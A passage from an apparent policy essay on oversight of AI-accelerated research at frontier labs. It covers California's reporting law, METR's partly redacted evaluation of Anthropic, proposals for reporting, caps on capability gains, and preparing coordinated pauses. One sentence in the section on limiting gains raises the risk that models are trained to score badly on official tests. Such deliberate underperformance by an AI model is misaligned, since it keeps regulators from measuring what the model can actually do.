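California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. But the law doesn't specifically require figures that would reveal a takeoff, such as the share of research that AI does or how fast models improve. And if progress became ten times faster, two and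 a half years' worth of progress at the old pace would fit into the three months between summaries.

Much of what the public knows about Anthropic therefore comes from information the company chose to release, or from outsiders it chose to give access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text. Anthropic used neither right, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. It did, however, remove evidence from METR's later study of the acceleration.

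### Reporting how much research AI does

Better reporting is the easiest way to gain time. Chan and colleagues want companies to report AI's share of their research work and standard figures on the pace of progress. Companies would also report how they decide to use a new model more widely in their own research, who oversees it, and any incidents involving it. The reports would go to governments and outside auditors, so companies would not have to publish everything.

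Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a voluntary start. It gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

Evaluators based permanently inside the company could shorten the delay considerably. METR published its findings only a week after its access ended, so the investigation itself took most of the time. Permanent evaluators could follow the figures from month to month without starting a new investigation each time. Chan and colleagues compare this with nuclear regulation and banking, where the government supervises companies continuously. Alternatively, independent evaluators could test each model before the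 company uses it internally.

The main objection is the one Anthropic gave for removing METR's evidence, that the details could help other companies speed up. If so, publishing them could make a takeoff faster, but the objection doesn't rule out giving them to a government that can keep them secret. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the evidence from Anthropic. METR says the redactions leave readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

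A government may learn of a takeoff in time and still do nothing useful if it has no plan for what to do when the reported figures change.

### Limiting the gains in each period

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given time. A company that reached the limit early would have to wait. Governments could also make further development conditional on adequate safety measures, such as good monitoring of automated research. Either rule would give safety teams time to finish their work on one model before the next arrived.

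Compliance with a limit would be hard to measure. If the rule allowed no more than double the old pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic would be too uncertain to show whether the company had broken it. Companies might also train models to score badly on the official tests, or build specialised systems like Model 2 that are better at research than their general scores suggest. Regulators could allow for measurement error by setting the limit lower, but they would then stop some companies that had done nothing dangerous.

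Slower progress would also delay the benefits of AI, including new medical treatments. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse its power by slowing every company except a favoured one. Clear rules written before a crisis, and applied by someone other than the officials who buy AI from these companies, would reduce this risk.

### Preparing to pause

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, citing AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. In February, Anthropic had given up its own commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says the company had promised that, past a certain threshold, it would stop training a model unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. An executive said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if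 competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on the best models. This argument is reasonable when several companies are almost level, but every one of them can make it, so none of them stops. It therefore supports a shared agreement, but gives little reason to expect companies to reach one without help from governments.

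To make an agreement possible, countries would need ways to check each other's compliance. Chan and colleagues want researchers to develop these methods now. They cite the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* on treaties to slow AI progress and on how to check compliance with them. They also propose closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, and procedures for pausing particular research jobs, so that a company could stop its AI researchers for a month while still serving customers.

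Verification is the weakest part of these plans. A large data centre is hard to hide, but inspectors would have to distinguish automated research from ordinary use of the same chips. They would also need access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets. A country that suspected cheating might abandon the agreement or threaten force, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments share information about incidents and rehearse a takeoff in war games.

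A pause would hold back more progress if AI were advancing faster. At the old pace, a six-month pause would hold back six months of progress, but at ten times that pace it would hold back what used to take five years. Preparing a pause would take just as long either way. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to write emergency plans and set up the legal powers in advance, so that officials would only have to activate them when the evidence came.

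Anthropic has kept one narrower commitment. If it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. A takeoff could make the condition about competitors easier to meet, because the leader's advantage might grow. The company in the earlier example, with a lead of 15 months' progress at the old pace, could stop for 15 months before its rival caught up, provided the rival didn't speed up too. But it would first have to know how far behind the rival was, and companies keep their best models secret from one another as well as from the public.
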